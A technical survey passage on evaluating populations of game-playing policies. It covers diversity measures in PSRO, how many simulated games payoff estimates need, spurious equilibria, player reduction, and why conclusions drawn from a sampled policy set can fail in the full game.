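Behavioural diversity compares what policies do, while response diversity compares their results against opponents. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) measures behaviour by how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. It argues that neither kind of diversity is enough alone. In a maze, for example, two policies that differ by only one turn can get completely different results. A method that rewarded both kinds had the lowest exploitability in the paper's two smaller games, and the largest goal difference against opponents of various levels in a football simulator.

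Behavioural measures don't need the payoff matrix. *Simulation-Free PSRO* points out that methods that skip the simulated matches can therefore use them.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, raised a more basic objection to payoff diversity. They proved that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower exploitability. One of their examples gives the first player improved versions of rock, paper and scissors. Each improved version beats its ordinary namesake instead of tying with it:

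| First player's policy | vs Rock | vs Paper | vs Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Improved rock** | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Improved paper** | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Candidate 1: improved scissors** | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Candidate 2: half rock, half improved rock** | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The first player already has the top three policies. The opponents in the population so far play only rock and paper, so the matrix has no column for scissors. In those two columns, improved scissors has the same payoffs as ordinary scissors, so it gets no diversity bonus. Candidate 2 has a row unlike any mixture of the other rows, so a payoff measure ranks it higher.

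This is the wrong choice against an opponent who can also play scissors. By mixing the first three policies, the first player can guarantee an average payoff of 0.2. Adding improved scissors raises this to $\tfrac13$, the most that any mixture in the game can guarantee. Candidate 2 adds nothing, because it never does better than improved rock and does worse against rock. A bonus for unusual payoffs can even reward a policy for losing differently from the others.

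Yao and colleagues instead measure what they call policy-space diversity, which is how far a new policy's actions are from those of the nearest mixture of existing policies. This behavioural measure compares the new policy with every possible mixture of existing ones, whereas Liu and colleagues compared it only with the current equilibrium. Adding a policy outside all these mixtures can never raise the population's lowest achievable exploitability.

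However, adding a policy from outside the existing mixtures doesn't always help. Candidate 2 adds nothing, even though it is also outside every mixture of the first three policies, none of which ever plays ordinary rock. Measuring diversity in policy space avoids overlooking improved scissors, but it doesn't show which of two unfamiliar policies is useful.

### Does more diversity lower exploitability?

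Yao and colleagues compared their method with PSRO, rectified Nash and Pipeline PSRO. Pipeline PSRO trains several levels of responses at once and freezes each when it stops improving. In Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel, their method reached the lowest exploitability. In eight-card Goofspiel, which was too large to calculate exploitability exactly, it won 58 percent of games against PSRO, 63 percent against Pipeline PSRO and 64 percent against rectified Nash. Rectified Nash won only 39 percent against PSRO.

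The best value of $\lambda$ was usually above zero but differed from game to game, and Yao and colleagues had no rule for choosing it.

A later test is less favourable. In their comparison on 13-card Goofspiel, Zhang and colleagues also ran PSRO with the policy-space bonus, using four different solvers. The table shows estimated exploitability with and without it:

| Solver | Bonus | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
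|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | No | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| | Yes | 0.670 | 0.335 | 0.211 |
| **α-Rank** | No | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| | Yes | 0.599 | 0.251 | 0.160 |
| **Projected replicator dynamics** | No | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| | Yes | 0.739 | 0.562 | 0.309 |
| **Uniform** | No | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| | Yes | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |

At first, the bonus made exploitability worse with every solver. By the end, it had clearly helped with the uniform solver and projected replicator dynamics. The final differences for Nash and α-Rank were smaller than the variation between runs. The bonus may have hurt at first because early policies still have basic skills to learn, and it rewards them for something else.

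The uniform solver gained the most from the bonus. A bonus may add less with the Nash solver because the best response is already trained against the current equilibrium's weaknesses, a focus the uniform solver lacks.

In Global PSRO, Zhang and colleagues trained some of the candidate policies with a diversity bonus but still chose among the candidates by estimated exploitability. The bonus helped most in Leduc poker, with smaller or inconsistent gains in the other games. Under this selection rule, an unusual policy that adds nothing takes some training time but is unlikely to be selected.

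## How are payoffs estimated, and how many games does that take?

Each entry in a payoff matrix is an average over simulated games, so it is rarely exactly right. Suppose policy A beats policy B in 51 percent of games in the long run. In a sample of 100 games, A's win rate has a standard error, or typical error, of about 5 percentage points, and B will win more games than A about 38 percent of the time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games.

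Researchers can sometimes remove part of the noise by correcting for luck. In the Trading Agent Competition's supply-chain game, simulating one year took seven hours of processor time, and profits depended heavily on how much customers happened to demand. Wellman and colleagues describe how analysts estimated the effect of demand on profits and adjusted each result for unusually high or low demand. This cut the amount of simulation they needed by up to half.

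### From payoff errors to regret

Suppose every entry in the matrix is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. An equilibrium of the estimated game is then a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the true game among the same policies, which means that no player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching to another of those policies. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, give a short proof. Let $u$ be the true payoffs, $\hat{u}$ the estimated ones, and $\sigma$ an equilibrium of the estimated game. For any policy $s_i$ that player $i$ could switch to,

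$$u_i(s_i,\sigma_{-i}) \le \hat{u}_i(s_i,\sigma_{-i}) + \varepsilon \le \hat{u}_i(\sigma) + \varepsilon \le u_i(\sigma) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The middle step holds because $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the estimated game, so no player can gain by switching strategies in that game. The other two steps hold because a mixture's payoff is a weighted average of entries, so its error can't exceed the largest error among those entries.

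The factor of 2 arises because the estimated payoff can be too high for a player's current policy and too low for the alternative. If the true payoffs are 0.50 and 0.60 and both estimates are 0.55, the solver may pick the first policy. The player's payoff is then 0.10 lower than it could have been, even though each estimate is off by only 0.05.

*Learning Simulation-Based Games from Data* (Areyan Viqueira, Greenwald and colleagues, 2019) shows that, conversely, every true equilibrium has a regret of at most $2\varepsilon$ in the estimated game. A list of every combination of strategies with an estimated regret of at most $2\varepsilon$ therefore includes every true equilibrium, and nothing on the list has a true regret above $4\varepsilon$.

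### The number of games

To use these results, you need to know how many games will bring every entry within $\varepsilon$. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and $m$ independent games, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error in one entry:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{u} - u| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $K$ entries, the chance that at least one is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $K$ times as large. This step is called a union bound. Setting the result equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

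$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

In a symmetric game where one side wins and the other loses, 20 policies form 190 pairings of different policies. Each pairing needs only one average, because B's win rate against A is 1 minus A's win rate against B. Pairing a policy with a copy of itself requires no games, because its win rate is known to be one half. For an error of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, $m = \ln(380/0.05)/0.005$, or 1,788 games per pairing. The table shows how this number changes with the requirements.

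| Policies | Largest error | Confidence | Games per pairing | Total games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 0.05 | 95% | 1,788 | 339,720 |
| **20** | 0.05 | 99% | 2,110 | 400,900 |
| **20** | 0.025 | 95% | 7,149 | 1,358,310 |
| **40** | 0.05 | 95% | 2,070 | 1,614,600 |

Increasing accuracy takes many more extra games than increasing confidence. Doubling the number of policies adds only 16 percent to the games per pairing, but the total rises almost fivefold because there are 780 pairings instead of 190. Even the 340,000 games in the first row guarantee only that no player could raise its win rate by more than 10 percentage points by switching to another of the 20 policies.

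Published matrices are often estimated from far fewer games. Tuyls and colleagues applied the bound to three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, whose pairings had 63, 65 and 133 recorded games. The bound gave only 78 percent confidence that every estimated win rate was within 0.15 of its true value, which allows a regret of up to 0.30.

The required number of games also grows with the square of the payoff range. Tuyls and colleagues examined a payoff matrix from PSRO in Leduc poker, with three policies per player, payoffs between −13 and 13, and 100 games per combination of policies. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence would have taken 886,000 games per combination. With 100 games, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most about 4.7 at the same confidence, while the estimates ranged only from −6.10 to 1.06.

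Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it uses only the range of the payoffs, so it has to allow for the largest variance possible within that range. Bennett's inequality also uses the payoffs' actual variance. If the stronger policy won at least 95 percent of games in all 190 pairings, the version that Wellman and colleagues give would require 459 games per pairing, compared with 1,788 under Hoeffding's. If the policies were evenly matched, it would require 1,907.

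Both inequalities assume that the games are independent. A policy that remembers its opponent from one game to the next breaks this assumption, so the analyst has to treat a whole series of games as one sample.

### Spurious equilibria

A spurious equilibrium is an equilibrium of the estimated game but not of the true one. In the example of A and B, both players should choose A, which wins 51 percent of the time. In the 38 percent of samples where B wins more games, the estimated game has both players choosing B. This error matters little to someone who only wants a good policy, since B's true regret is 0.01, but it misleads an analyst who wants to know which policy rational players would choose.

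Wellman and colleagues measured how common this is in sequential auctions with three bidders and four goods. The bidding rule was the same as in their other three-bidder auction, but with fractions of 0, 0.5 and 1. The bidders drew their valuations from different distributions, so they were not interchangeable and all 27 combinations counted separately. They generated 100 random games and estimated each game's payoffs from 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 samples per combination. At each stage, they recorded which combinations passed as approximate equilibria and compared these with the equilibria found from 10,000 samples.

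With 100 samples, many of the equilibria were spurious, and the number of spurious ones fell steadily as the samples increased. Part of this decline comes from the test itself, because the researchers set the permitted regret according to the number of samples. With few samples, they have to permit more regret to avoid missing true equilibria, which also lets in more false ones.

Areyan Viqueira and colleagues found the same pattern in a congestion game, in which players share resources that become less valuable as more players use them. The game had one true equilibrium in pure strategies. Their method found it in all 200 trials at each of four sample sizes, and false equilibria became rarer as the sample size grew.

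### Confidence intervals for regret and rankings

The bounds above tell an analyst how many games to plan for. Once the games are finished, the data themselves usually give a sharper idea of the error. A common method is the bootstrap, which reuses the recorded games to imitate fresh samples:

1. Solve the estimated game and keep its equilibrium.
2. For each combination of policies, draw as many payoffs as there are in the original data, at random and with replacement, and average them.
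3. Calculate the regret of the original equilibrium in this new matrix.
4. Repeat many times and look at the spread of regrets.

Wellman and colleagues estimated regret in an auction with two bidders, two goods and two strategies, which is small enough that the true payoffs can be calculated. The true regret was 0.01. With 20 samples per combination of strategies, a bound based on Bennett's inequality guaranteed only that each estimated payoff was within about 5.63 of its true value, which allows a regret of more than 11. Fifty bootstrap samples gave a median regret of 0.16, with 95 percent of the values below 0.72.

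The bootstrap only resamples the recorded games, so it can't account for outcomes missing from them. If a policy suffers a disastrous loss once in a thousand games, a sample of 20 games will probably contain no such loss, and then no resample will either. The bootstrap also treats the policies as fixed, so its intervals leave out variation between training runs.

Rankings are harder to estimate than regret, because a small error can reverse the order of two similar policies. Telling apart two payoffs that differ by 0.02 requires both errors to be below 0.01. For the 20 policies above, this would take 44,680 games per pairing.

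Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues studied this problem for α-Rank in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*. In its strictest form, α-Rank depends only on which of two payoffs is larger. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval around each payoff and continues simulating until the two intervals no longer overlap. Easy comparisons finish early, which leaves more games for close ones. If two payoffs are exactly equal, no such procedure is guaranteed to finish.

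They tested the algorithm on a table of results for the ten football teams from Liu and colleagues' experiments. The ranking depends on 900 comparisons, and most versions of the algorithm used the whole budget of 100,000 games. Setting a stricter limit on errors could make the results worse, because several versions kept simulating the same pairing until they had settled it. They then used most of the budget on a few close comparisons and never settled the rest.

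Rowland and colleagues also turned intervals for payoffs into intervals for rankings. They searched for the highest and lowest scores each policy could receive under any payoff table consistent with the payoff intervals. If two policies' score intervals overlap widely, the data don't support placing one above the other.

### Which entries to simulate

An analyst can look for an equilibrium without simulating every entry in the payoff table. If two players have 20 policies each, there are 400 combinations, but checking whether one combination of pure strategies is an equilibrium requires only its own payoffs and those of the 38 combinations that differ from it by one player's choice. Minimum-regret-first search records the largest gain from switching found so far for each combination, picks the combination where this gain is smallest, and simulates another switch from it. According to Wellman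 and colleagues, it typically confirms a combination with low regret after simulating a small fraction of the table.

A simple procedure also guarantees a regret of at most half the payoff range after evaluating 39 of the 400 combinations, if their payoffs are exact. It starts with any policy $a$ for the first player, finds the second player's best response $b$ to $a$, and then finds the first player's best response $c$ to $b$. The second player plays $b$, and the first plays $a$ or $c$ with equal probability. Each player therefore plays a best response half the time, and the other half falls short of one by at most the full payoff range. The guarantee is weak, but finding an exact equilibrium can require all 400 combinations.

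Progressive sampling takes noise into account. It simulates all combinations a few times, calculates confidence intervals, and stops simulating any combination that it has measured accurately enough or shown to be an unlikely equilibrium. The rest get more games in the next round. Each check adds another chance of an error caused by noise, so the intervals have to be somewhat wider than for a single check. In experiments by Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, this method reached the same error as equal sampling, and often a lower one, with significantly fewer games.

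The proof of the $2\varepsilon$ result suggests a way to reduce the number of games further. A player's regret depends on its payoffs against the policies the opponent uses in equilibrium. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) therefore weights each payoff error by the probability that the opponent plays that policy. Suppose the opponent plays two policies half the time each and never plays a third. If a player's estimated payoffs against the three policies are off by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30 respectively, the original bound on its regret is $2 \times 0.30 = 0.60$. The weighted bound is $2 \times (0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.04) = 0.06$. In tests on three artificial games, the new bounds were four to six times tighter than the original one.

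If each player's equilibrium strategy uses three of its 20 policies, either player's regret depends only on the 111 of 400 entries in which at least one player uses an equilibrium policy, so the other 289 can be guesses. An analyst doesn't know the equilibrium in advance, so the method of Lanier and colleagues estimates it while simulating entries. Several small neural networks learn to predict missing payoffs from those already simulated. The algorithm finds equilibria for many plausible versions of the matrix, then simulates the entry with the highest product of two numbers: how often the equilibria use it and how much the networks' predictions for it differ. It also simulates some entries at random, because the networks can predict similar payoffs for two policies that actually earn very different ones.

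Predicting payoffs introduces another source of error. In the auction from the first section, averaging the neighbouring payoffs of 51.5 and 44.2 gives an estimate of 47.85 for a bidder at 0.4 against two at 0.3, but the simulated payoff is 50.48. More simulation of the neighbours wouldn't remove this error.

Within PSRO, Lanier and colleagues' method found less exploitable equilibria than minimum-regret-first search and progressive sampling did with the same number of simulated entries. Progressive sampling could not rule out even one combination with so few games. Predicting payoffs accounted for 62 percent of the improvement over random sampling, and choosing which entries to simulate accounted for the other 38 percent. The method's advantage depends on learning from payoffs in earlier rounds. Minimum-regret-first search did better with a fixed set of policies and few simulations.

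### Games with many players

With more players, the number of combinations quickly becomes the main problem. If 25 players choose among five policies, there are $5^{25}$ combinations, about 300 quadrillion. When the players are interchangeable, the payoffs depend only on how many players use each policy. A heuristic payoff table therefore has one row for each set of counts, listing the average payoff of each policy in use. In the three-bidder auction, one row covers all the cases with two bidders at 0.3 and one at 0.5. The bidders at 0.3 earn 44.7 each, and the bidder at 0.5 earns 44.2.

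For $n$ players and $k$ policies, the number of rows is

$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}.$$

For 25 players and five policies, this is 23,751. At 1,000 simulations per row, the table would take nearly 24 million simulations.

Player reduction replaces such a game with a smaller one. A reduced game with five players and five policies needs only 126 rows. The simulations still involve all 25 players, but only in certain combinations.

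In hierarchical reduction, each of the five players chooses one policy for five of the original 25. This can create false equilibria because none of the original players can switch policy alone. For example, if each player can contribute to a shared project, a contribution might lower the contributor's payoff by 3 and raise every player's payoff by 1, including the contributor's. In the full game, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 2, so nobody contributes in the only equilibrium. In the reduced game, five of the original players start contributing together. Each loses 3 and gains 5, so everyone contributes in the only equilibrium.

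Deviation-preserving reduction avoids this mistake. Each of the five players controls one original player and treats each of the other four as a group of six, for a total of 25. When a player switches policy, only one of the 25 original players changes, as in the full game. A profile in which everyone uses the same policy is an equilibrium of the reduced game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the full game. The method needs more simulation because the table's 126 rows contain 350 payoffs, and each payoff comes from a different line-up of the 25 players.

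Reducing the number of players can still produce false equilibria in mixed strategies. Suppose 25 traders each decide whether to enter a market. Entering pays 1 if at most six others enter and −1 if more do, while staying out pays 0. The reduced game treats the other 24 traders as four groups of six, and each group enters or stays out together, so entering pays 1 if at most one group enters. When each group enters with probability 0.386, this happens half the time. Entering then pays 0 on average, the same as staying out, so the mixture looks like an equilibrium. In the full game, the other 24 traders decide separately. At the same probability, at most six of them enter only 12 percent of the time, so entering loses about 0.76 on average and every trader would rather stay out.

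Wellman and colleagues note that the error from player reduction can be arbitrarily large in the worst case, but that it has been reasonably small in a range of natural games. One study they cite used four or six players to represent financial markets with up to 216 traders, and found that the added regret was small compared with the ordinary variation in the simulations. An analyst can also test a candidate equilibrium in the full game without filling in the table. In the 25-player example, 24 players draw their policies from the mixture while the remaining player tries each of the five policies in turn. If one of the five earns clearly more than the mixture, the candidate is not an equilibrium.

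### PSRO without separate simulations

PSRO adds new entries to its payoff matrix in every round. The shared recordings of Bighashdel and colleagues reduce the number of games needed to train new policies, but not the number needed to estimate the matrix. *Simulation-Free PSRO* gives an example with four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per combination. Going from nine to ten policies per player adds $10^4 - 9^4 = 3{,}439$ combinations, which take about 3.4 million games to estimate, while training one best response usually takes around 10,000 games.

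The paper's method avoids these extra games by reusing results from training. A new policy already plays against the existing ones while it learns, so the algorithm records its average score against each of them in an approximate payoff matrix. In a symmetric zero-sum game, reversing the signs gives the opponents' scores.

The algorithm also limits the population to a window of 30 policies. When the window is full, it uses the rough matrix to sort the policies into Nash clusters and removes the least-used policy from the weakest cluster. It doesn't simply remove the policy with the lowest average, because that policy may still be needed as an opponent.

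Training opponents can also be chosen without the matrix. In the version used for Goofspiel, the mixture of opponents shifts during training towards those that have recently done well against the learner. Opponent $i$ is chosen with probability proportional to $\exp(\eta \hat{S}_i)$, where $\hat{S}_i$ is its average score over its last 1,000 games and $\eta$ sets how strongly the mixture favours successful opponents.

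Standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long as the new method in Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. The new method also reached lower exploitability than the other methods in both two-player games, though in Leduc poker it only narrowly beat PSRO with the policy-space diversity bonus.

Reusing scores recorded during training makes the payoff matrix less accurate, because they include games from before the policy finished learning. If its win rate against an opponent rises steadily from 20 to 80 percent during training, the recorded average is 50 percent, although the finished policy wins 80 percent. Unlike sampling error, this error doesn't shrink with more games. The bounds from Hoeffding's inequality also don't apply, because they assume that every game in an average involves the same two policies.

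A rough matrix may be good enough for finding a weak policy to remove, but it is less suitable for deciding how to mix the final policies, which standard PSRO does by solving the matrix. In its comparison, the paper calculates every method's exploitability from an equilibrium mixture of its policies. The low exploitability therefore shows that the method trained good policies, but not that a user with only the rough matrix could find the right mixture. The paper's convergence proof also assumes an accurate matrix and removes only policies with zero probability in the equilibrium, whereas the actual algorithm may remove one that the equilibrium uses.

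### A limit that more games can't remove

These guarantees apply only to the sampled policies. In rock-paper-scissors without scissors, the payoffs are exact and $\varepsilon$ is 0, but a player who can choose scissors beats the equilibrium policy, paper, every time.

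## Can a policy that dominates the sample fail in the full game?

We assume that every payoff in the matrix is exact, to isolate the effect of missing policies. Some conclusions then hold no matter what other policies exist, but adding a single policy can overturn others.

### Dominance can disappear but never appear

As *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) defines it, policy $a$ strictly dominates policy $b$ if

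$$u(a,t) > u(b,t) \quad \text{for every } t \in T.$$

Here $T$ contains every opponent in the full game, or every combination of opponents if a policy faces several at once. The inequality holds for every member of $T$, so it also holds for those in any sample. A policy that dominates another in the full game therefore also dominates it in any sample that contains both.

A policy that dominates another in the sample may not dominate it in the full game. Suppose $a$ earns more than $b$ against every sampled opponent. Adding one opponent against which $b$ earns at least as much as $a$ ends the dominance. Adding more opponents can't restore it, or create dominance between two policies where there was none, because the earlier opponents remain in the game.

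A policy that dominates the sample can fail in the full game, as the three-strategy game used earlier to compare solvers shows. With only $a_1$ and $a_3$ in the sample, $a_3$ earns 3 more than $a_1$ against either opponent, so it dominates. Against $a_2$, however, $a_3$ loses 2, while $a_1$ loses only 0.1. So $a_3$ does not dominate $a_1$ in the full game, though $a_2$, which was not in the sample, does.

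A policy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and does better against at least one opponent. If the sample contains no such opponent, the two policies look identical, as improved scissors and ordinary scissors did when the opponents played only rock and paper. A mixture of policies can also dominate a policy that no single policy dominates, but this shows only if the sample contains every policy in the mixture.

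The table compares dominance with other claims, for a sample that contains both A and B:

| Claim | If true in the full game, is it true in the sample? | If true in the sample, is it true in the full game? |
|---|---|---|
| **A beats B** | Yes | Yes |
| **A dominates B** | Yes | Not always |
| **A is a best response to B** | Yes | Not always |
| **A mixture is an equilibrium** | Yes, if the sample contains all its policies | Not always |
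| **A has the highest average** | Not always | Not always |

A head-to-head result depends on only one entry of the matrix, so adding or removing other policies doesn't change it. An average is the least stable measure because any addition or removal can change it. For example, Crusher loses its lead over Steady if Novice is removed.

In games where players can see each other's strategies, no strategy even weakly dominates all possible alternatives, so *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) limits its dominance claims to a given pool of candidates.

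### Regret within a sample is a lower bound

An analyst who measures regret using only the sampled policies $X_i$, instead of all the policies $S_i$ open to player $i$, takes the maximum over fewer alternatives:

$$\max_{s \in X_i} u_i(s,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \;\le\; \max_{s \in S_i} u_i(s,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma).$$

A player's regret in the sample is at most its regret in the full game, and the two are equal only if the sample contains a best response from the full game. High regret in the sample therefore proves that the player could do better, but a player with low regret may still have a better policy available outside the sample.

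Wang and colleagues constructed a game in which the sample's equilibrium is the worst possible choice. The table shows the row player's payoffs in this symmetric zero-sum game:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$b_1$** | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **$b_2$** | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| **$b_3$** | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the sample contains only $b_1$ and $b_2$. Then $b_2$ dominates $b_1$, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose $b_2$. In the full game, each could gain 5 by switching to $b_3$, so exploitability is 10. If both chose the dominated policy $b_1$, each could gain only 2, and exploitability would be 4.

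Mixing the two policies doesn't change this. If the players choose $b_2$, the policy that dominates the sample, with probabilities $p$ and $q$, exploitability is $4 + 3(p+q)$, which rises whenever either player chooses $b_2$ more often.

A milder version of the problem appears in Kuhn poker. Wang and colleagues drew random samples of five, seven and nine strategies per player, with five samples of each size. The samples' equilibria had an average exploitability of 0.53. A numerical search found other mixtures of the same strategies that averaged 0.32. That search needs best responses from the full game, so it can't be used in games where nobody can compute them.

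In such games, researchers often pool the policies from several training runs and measure regret within the pool. Wang and colleagues tested this method in Leduc poker, where they could also compute the true regret. They ran PSRO three times with each of three solvers: Nash, uniform and projected replicator dynamics. Each run produced 150 policies per player, which made a pool of 1,350. The equilibria from the uniform solver's runs had lower regret than those from the other solvers within the pool, but higher regret in the full game.

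The pool therefore ranked the methods incorrectly, despite its size. Wang and colleagues suggest that the uniform solver's policies, because they trained equally against all earlier opponents, are harder for the other solvers' policies to exploit. An exact best response could still exploit them. Pooled regret underestimates every method's true regret, and if it underestimates some more than others, the ranking it gives is unreliable.

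### Three Go programs

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example from Go, using results for two versions of AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70 percent of games, the policy version won every game against Zen, and Zen beat the value version in 60 percent of games.

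With only two policies in a symmetric zero-sum game, the winner of their match always dominates the loser. If A beats B by $m$, then A earns $m$ against B, while B earns 0 against a copy of itself. Against A, B earns $-m$, while A earns 0 against its own copy. Each pair of Go programs therefore has a dominant member, and in each case the missing program beats it:

| Programs in the sample | Dominant program | Its win rate against the missing program |
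|---|---|---|
| **Value version, policy version** | Value version | 40% against Zen |
| **Policy version, Zen** | Policy version | 30% against the value version |
| **Zen, value version** | Zen | 0% against the policy version |

With all three programs in the sample, none dominates another. If the payoff is the win rate minus one half, the three victories are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. In a cycle of three, each program's equilibrium weight is proportional to the payoff in the match between the other two. The weights are therefore in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.2, which gives 62.5 percent for the value version, 12.5 percent for the policy version and 25 percent for Zen. Against this mixture, the value version's expected payoff is $0.125 \times 0.2 - 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0$, and the other two also have an expected payoff of 0.

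The policy version has the best average of the three because it always beats Zen, but it has the smallest weight, so these weights are not a ranking. If the policy version appeared more often, the value version could profit by beating it.

Elo ratings can't represent this cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues compared them with an extension that gives each program two more numbers, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and adds $c_1 c_2' - c_2 c_1'$ to the difference in ratings, where the primes mark the opponent's numbers. This is the payoff formula of the disc game. They fitted both systems to results for eight programs, including these three:

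| Match | Actual win rate | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value version against policy version** | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| **Policy version against Zen** | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| **Zen against value version** | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while the extended system gets all three right. However, these matches were already in the data for both systems, and describing them is easier than predicting results against a program that has never played.

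Omidshafiei and colleagues found no cycles among seven versions of AlphaGo, and the version that combined both networks with simulated playouts dominated the rest. Adding Zen creates a cycle, so an analyst with only the AlphaGo matrix might wrongly conclude that Go is transitive. When the same researchers sampled a much wider range of policies for Go on a 3-by-3 board, the game looked strongly cyclic. The small board may explain some of the difference from the AlphaGo results, but not the cycle with Zen.

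### Cycles that a sample shows only in part

In their 2019 paper on open-ended learning, Balduzzi and colleagues make the general argument that a policy that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that the sample only partly contains. They argue that without assumptions about the game's structure, a finite population supports no strong conclusions about the full game. They compare this to exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent can't learn the value of actions it never tries. They suggest that training against random mixtures of opponents would eventually uncover what is missing, but this doesn't indicate how long it would take.

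The argument shows that a hidden cycle is always possible, but not that one is likely. A sample can support much stronger conclusions if the analyst knows something about how payoffs behave across the whole game.

Transitivity is the most powerful assumption. If payoffs are differences in ratings, then for any opponent $w$,

$$\phi(A,w) - \phi(B,w) = \big[f(A)-f(w)\big] - \big[f(B)-f(w)\big] = \phi(A,B).$$

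If the payoff between any two policies is the difference between their ratings, and A beats B by 0.1, then A does 0.1 better than B against every possible opponent. One match then establishes that A dominates B in the full game. Under Elo, the margin varies with the opponent, but A still does better than B against all of them. The assumption that ratings determine the results is hard to justify from a sample. A pair of ratings can fit the result between any two policies perfectly, and the seven versions of AlphaGo showed no cycle until Zen was added.

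A weaker assumption is that the payoff matrix is low-rank, meaning that results depend on only a few numbers for each policy. In the extended Elo system, each policy has three numbers, so accurate win rates against three suitably different policies are enough to determine a new policy's numbers. The formula then predicts its results against all the others.

Balduzzi and colleagues report that many games have this kind of simple structure in practice. But researchers estimate the number of dimensions from the policies they have, and adding policies can raise that estimate but never lower it. Describing a new program with an ability that none of the earlier programs had may require a fourth number.

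When policies have an adjustable setting, such as the fraction of its value that a bidder bids, smooth payoffs let us extend a comparison against one opponent to similar opponents. Suppose A earns $m$ more than B against some sampled opponent, and that moving the opponent's setting by a distance $d$ changes either payoff by at most $Ld$. Then A does better than B against every opponent whose setting is less than $m/(2L)$ away.

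In the three-bidder auction, bidding 0.3 earns 7.3 more than bidding 0.5 when both opponents bid 0.3. If moving one opponent's fraction by 0.1 never changed a payoff by more than 4, then 0.3 would remain the better choice as long as that opponent's fraction stayed between 0.21 and 0.39. This guarantee covers only a narrow range, and many games have no such guarantee. In Colonel Blotto, an opponent can turn a draw into a win by moving a single coin.

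### Deleting policies that look dominated

Removing dominated strategies is a standard way to simplify a game, and it is safe in a finite game that the analyst knows completely. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* explains that repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies leads to the same reduced game regardless of the order of removal. This isn't always true for weakly dominated strategies.

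Deleting dominated policies from a growing sample can discard a policy that will matter later. Suppose double oracle plays rock-paper-scissors and deletes every policy that is dominated in the current sample. It starts with rock and adds the best response, paper. Paper dominates rock, so the algorithm deletes rock. It then adds scissors, the best response to paper, and deletes paper because scissors dominates it. The best response to scissors is rock, so the cycle repeats. Without the deletions, the sample would contain all three policies after two additions, and the algorithm would stop at the equal mixture.

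Deleting policies turned double oracle back into self-play, with the same endless cycle. Each deletion was correct for the matrix at that moment, but it did harm because the algorithm had not yet found the policy that would make the deleted one useful again.

Policies that look alike pose a similar risk. Omidshafiei and colleagues found pairs of football agents with closely related results and suggested that discarding or merging such agents during training could save computation. But two policies with identical results against a sample may get very different results against a new opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore distinguish "empirically indistinguishable" policies, which have the same results against the current population, from "behaviorally identical" ones, which have the same results against every opponent.

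It is safer to keep a copy of a weak-looking policy than to delete it, even after training against it stops. When a new policy arrives, the researcher can test it against the stored copies and resume training against any that have become useful. These tests require some simulation, but far less than training a deleted policy again.

### Removing half the policies at random

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the policies they had sampled. They had summarised games by features such as the number of three-policy cycles, to map which games resemble each other. For every game except rock-paper-scissors, they repeated the analysis ten times, each time discarding a random half of the policies, which left a matrix a quarter of the original size.

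The features stayed fairly stable for most games, and the map kept its overall shape. But the features of strongly cyclic games, such as Colonel Blotto and the disc game, varied more from trial to trial.

This is reassuring for the map, but much less so for claims about individual policies. A random half of a large population contains about an eighth of the original trios, but the share that form cycles stays the same on average. Whether one policy dominates another, however, can depend on a single opponent. In the ten-strategy games where only the last strategy closed a cycle, the other nine form a clean ranking, so a random half would omit the last strategy, and therefore contain no cycles, half the time.

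Random removal also leaves every type of policy represented. The board-game samples included up to 50 versions of each search program that differed only in their random seed, so discarding half the sample at random still leaves about half the versions of each. Leaving out a whole type of program would be a harder test, and closer to the real problem of a kind of policy that nobody thought of. Leaving the exploiters out of AlphaStar's matrix, for example, would hide nearly all of its strong cycles.

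### Searching for a profitable deviation

Removing policies can only show how results change within a known set. To test policies outside that set, a researcher can hold the other players at the supposed equilibrium and train a new policy to get a higher payoff than the equilibrium gives. If the new policy does so, the supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium of the full game.

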